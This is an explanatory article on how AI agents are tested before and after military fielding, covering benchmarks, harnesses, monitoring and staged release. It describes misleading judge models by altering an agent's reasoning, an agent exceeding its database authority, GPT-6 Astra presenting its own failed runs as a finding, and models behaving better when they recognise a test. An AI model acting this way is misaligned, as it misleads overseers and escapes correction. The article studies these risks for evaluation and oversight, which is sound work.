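One claim that tests before fielding can support is that an agent is fit for a limited role under stated conditions, such as planning fuel deliveries in one theatre from a fixed list of databases. These limits resemble the operational design domain of a self-driving car, which is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. However, a carmaker can list road types and weather much more easily than a headquarters can list what an enemy might do.

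Testers could judge an agent's steps as well as its final answer, since it may produce a good plan by using a database it had no authority to open. Language models often do this judging, as they did in Singapore's pilot, but they can be misled. The paper cites work by Khalifa and colleagues, who raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent by changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to pick out runs for people to examine, but not to certify a system.

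A separate program can enforce some limits by checking each action before the agent carries it out. For example, it could block any reassignment of a screening unit until the commander approves. Testers can examine this rule without predicting everything the agent might do. But no one can reduce an instruction like "support the main effort" to such a rule, so the method works best for a few clearly dangerous actions.

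Finally, testers can measure how much results vary between runs and state the range. An agent that succeeds at a daily task in 90 per cent of independent runs will succeed eight days in a row only 43 per cent of the time. Ignoring this variation can also make a new design look better than it is. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

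### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Results from current models support part of this argument, although they come from office work and puzzles rather than command posts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the research group Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many benchmarks. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on work that Epoch's staff do. Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable, and none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

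*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, explains the scoring. Each score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work met, so Epoch would still reject or revise work that scored 65 per cent. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it, which is a good reason to examine the steps behind it.

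In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had both averaged 65 per cent. If the tasks and grading were comparable in November, one company's update brought a gain of 17 points and the other's brought none. The index showed little of this difference, because the two companies' models had similar index scores both times. An index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 (166 against 164) but a lower score in software engineering (164 against 167).

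Mowshowitz offers a possible explanation for Astra's weaker work: the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and it is good at producing work that automated graders score highly. This is a reviewer's impression, but it fits a gap that appeared when people graded the work by hand.

One employer's tasks can't show how well the index predicts work in general. Epoch's grading also reflects its taste, and another firm might accept a chart that Epoch's designers find cluttered. But an organisation choosing between these models for research like Epoch's would learn more from testing them on a few dozen of its own tasks than from the index.

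### The setup is part of what was tested

The same model can also get very different scores on the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, the model can select notes to carry forward. The other setup is adapted to the model's provider. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long sessions so that the model can reuse earlier work.

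| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better with longer reasoning when it had only its notes. When its reasoning was preserved, it solved nearly everything at every reasoning length, and at lower cost. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

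Each score is more fairly credited to a combination of model, memory and effort setting than to the harness alone. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because a harness can only preserve reasoning that the model has done. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so anyone comparing results over time also needs to know the scoring version.

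The two setups differ mainly in memory, one of the properties that Richard and colleagues think established tests handle badly. If a headquarters bought GPT-6.2 Astra because of the 100 per cent score, then connected it to software that kept only written notes, it would be using a combination that scored 30 points lower. Conversely, a safety test in the standard setup could underestimate what the agent can do once given a better memory.

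### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or behaves as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. It may then behave better than it would in service. Similarly, in the years before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training, because its training includes many tests and rewards for doing well on them.

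Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The best model scored 0.83 on the ranking measure used for the sepsis models, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way, so researchers also have to compare its actions in matched situations that differ in how much they look like tests.

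Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. In December 2025 researchers at OpenAI described a method that is in effect a silent trial, in which a new model writes the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations that have had identifying details removed. The testers then count how often the replies show misbehaviour to forecast how often users will see it after release.

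A forecast must also allow for scale, because a fault that never appears in a few thousand test conversations may appear daily among billions. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to trigger a harmful reply, then extrapolated how the highest of these probabilities would rise as the number of queries grew. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But the extra queries came from the same source as the test queries, so the result doesn't show that the forecasts would still work if users asked different things.

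Replaying real use is harder with agents. A stored conversation contains everything the model needs for its next reply, but a new version of an agent may open a file that the old one never opened. The recording contains no response to that action, so testers must invent one, which makes the test partly a simulation.

### Staged release, monitoring and expiry dates

Some evidence about an agent can be gathered only once it is in service, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field it kept open to review after release. Their proposals include releasing the agent in stages, monitoring its behaviour, retesting it when it changes and letting old evidence expire.

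In a staged release, a few units use the agent first. As with the recogniser's 300 searches, 300 tasks would probably reveal a serious error that occurs in 1 per cent of them, and the error would do much less harm than if the whole force had started on the same day. But 300 tasks have only a 3 per cent chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and a force that ran 100,000 tasks a year would experience about ten such errors annually. Staged release also delays the benefits to everyone else if the agent works well.

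Monitoring compares an agent's recent behaviour, such as which tools it uses and in what order, with a baseline. If the baseline updates itself, it can shift along with a slow decline until poor performance looks normal, so monitoring also requires a fixed reference. One option is to keep a copy of the agent from when it passed testing and run a sample of live inputs through both versions. This takes extra computing, and a person must still decide whether a difference means that the agent has learned something useful or begun to perform worse.

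Getting data back from the field can be hard. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies' study of Air Force testing, told Federal News Network that companies usually send field data to a central cloud. Military systems may operate where that isn't possible, on equipment with tight limits on size, weight and power.

Retesting after every change takes a lot of work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an agent's success rate has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, testers need about 150 independent runs, even if they know the old rate exactly. If each run takes a person two hours, testing one update takes 300 hours. Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's first AI centre, said in a talk reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine that updates may come within hours or days. No staff could repeat a full trial that often. Automated checks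 would have to cover most updates, with human trials reserved for larger changes.

Shanahan suggested training people in each unit to do some of this testing, since a unit at war can't always send its software back to a central facility. That would be faster, but units might apply different standards, and a commander who needed the agent urgently could press the tester to pass it. Another way to save effort is to agree in advance on a limited range of changes and how to check them, as the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers do. That works for changes the maker can foresee, but not for much of what an agent learns through its memory.

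An expiry date makes whoever wants to keep using the agent responsible for renewing the evidence that supports its use. Evidence could lapse after 90 days, for example, or as soon as someone changes the model, adds a tool or brings in another subagent. It could also lapse when monitoring shows a large enough change in behaviour, but Richard and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how large that change should be. They want a named person or office to take responsibility for any remaining uncertainty. A useful system may lose its approval in the middle of an operation, and commanders will then want a waiver, but granting waivers routinely would make the expiry date meaningless.

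Test results also go out of date because agents improve. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a test of real freelance projects, the best agent at first produced work as good as a professional's in 2.5 per cent of cases, and a later agent using Fable 5 did so in 15.8 per cent. The newer agents had better models and better setups. An outdated result may therefore keep a good system out of use, which is another reason to repeat tests.

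### Testing later as a reason to field now

Continuous testing can let officials field a system before they have enough evidence, because they can always promise to do the missing tests later. Shanahan supports testing throughout a system's life but warned that competition with China could cut testing short, so that troops would discover in battle that a system doesn't work. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models and the cuts to its independent test office make that more likely.

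Testing in service is also a poor substitute for some earlier tests. Combat provides few confirmed results, so monitoring could show for months that an agent's behaviour was stable while its plans were consistently bad. The agent also becomes harder to withdraw once a staff has reorganised its work around it and lost practice at planning without it.

Casterline said that testing at fixed milestones can't keep up with changes on the ground, and Wallin worried that treating all AI alike would bog the Pentagon down in process. Both concerns are reasonable. An agent that drafts personnel forms can safely learn from its mistakes in service if someone checks the forms, but a single mistake by an agent that helps choose targets may be irreversible. Before releasing an agent, officials should therefore have evidence on the errors that nobody could correct, and should have written down which later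 results would make them withdraw it. If they can't name any, the continuing tests aren't determining whether the agent stays in use.

By this standard, outsiders can't yet judge Agent Network. In its June announcement, the department committed to testing and oversight throughout development and fielding, but no test results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Even if the detailed results have to stay secret, the department could say what role it has approved the agents for, who outside the programme judges the tests and what would trigger a retest.

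Human oversight will be the hardest part of the commitment to demonstrate. Richard and colleagues proposed no method for testing whether a person can effectively supervise such a system, because such a test requires experiments with operators, which were outside their review, and a measure of how stable the agent is. They also note that operators may approve nearly everything either because the agent is reliable or because approval has become routine. Planting bad options, as in the exercise suggested for Maven's users, would help show which is true.
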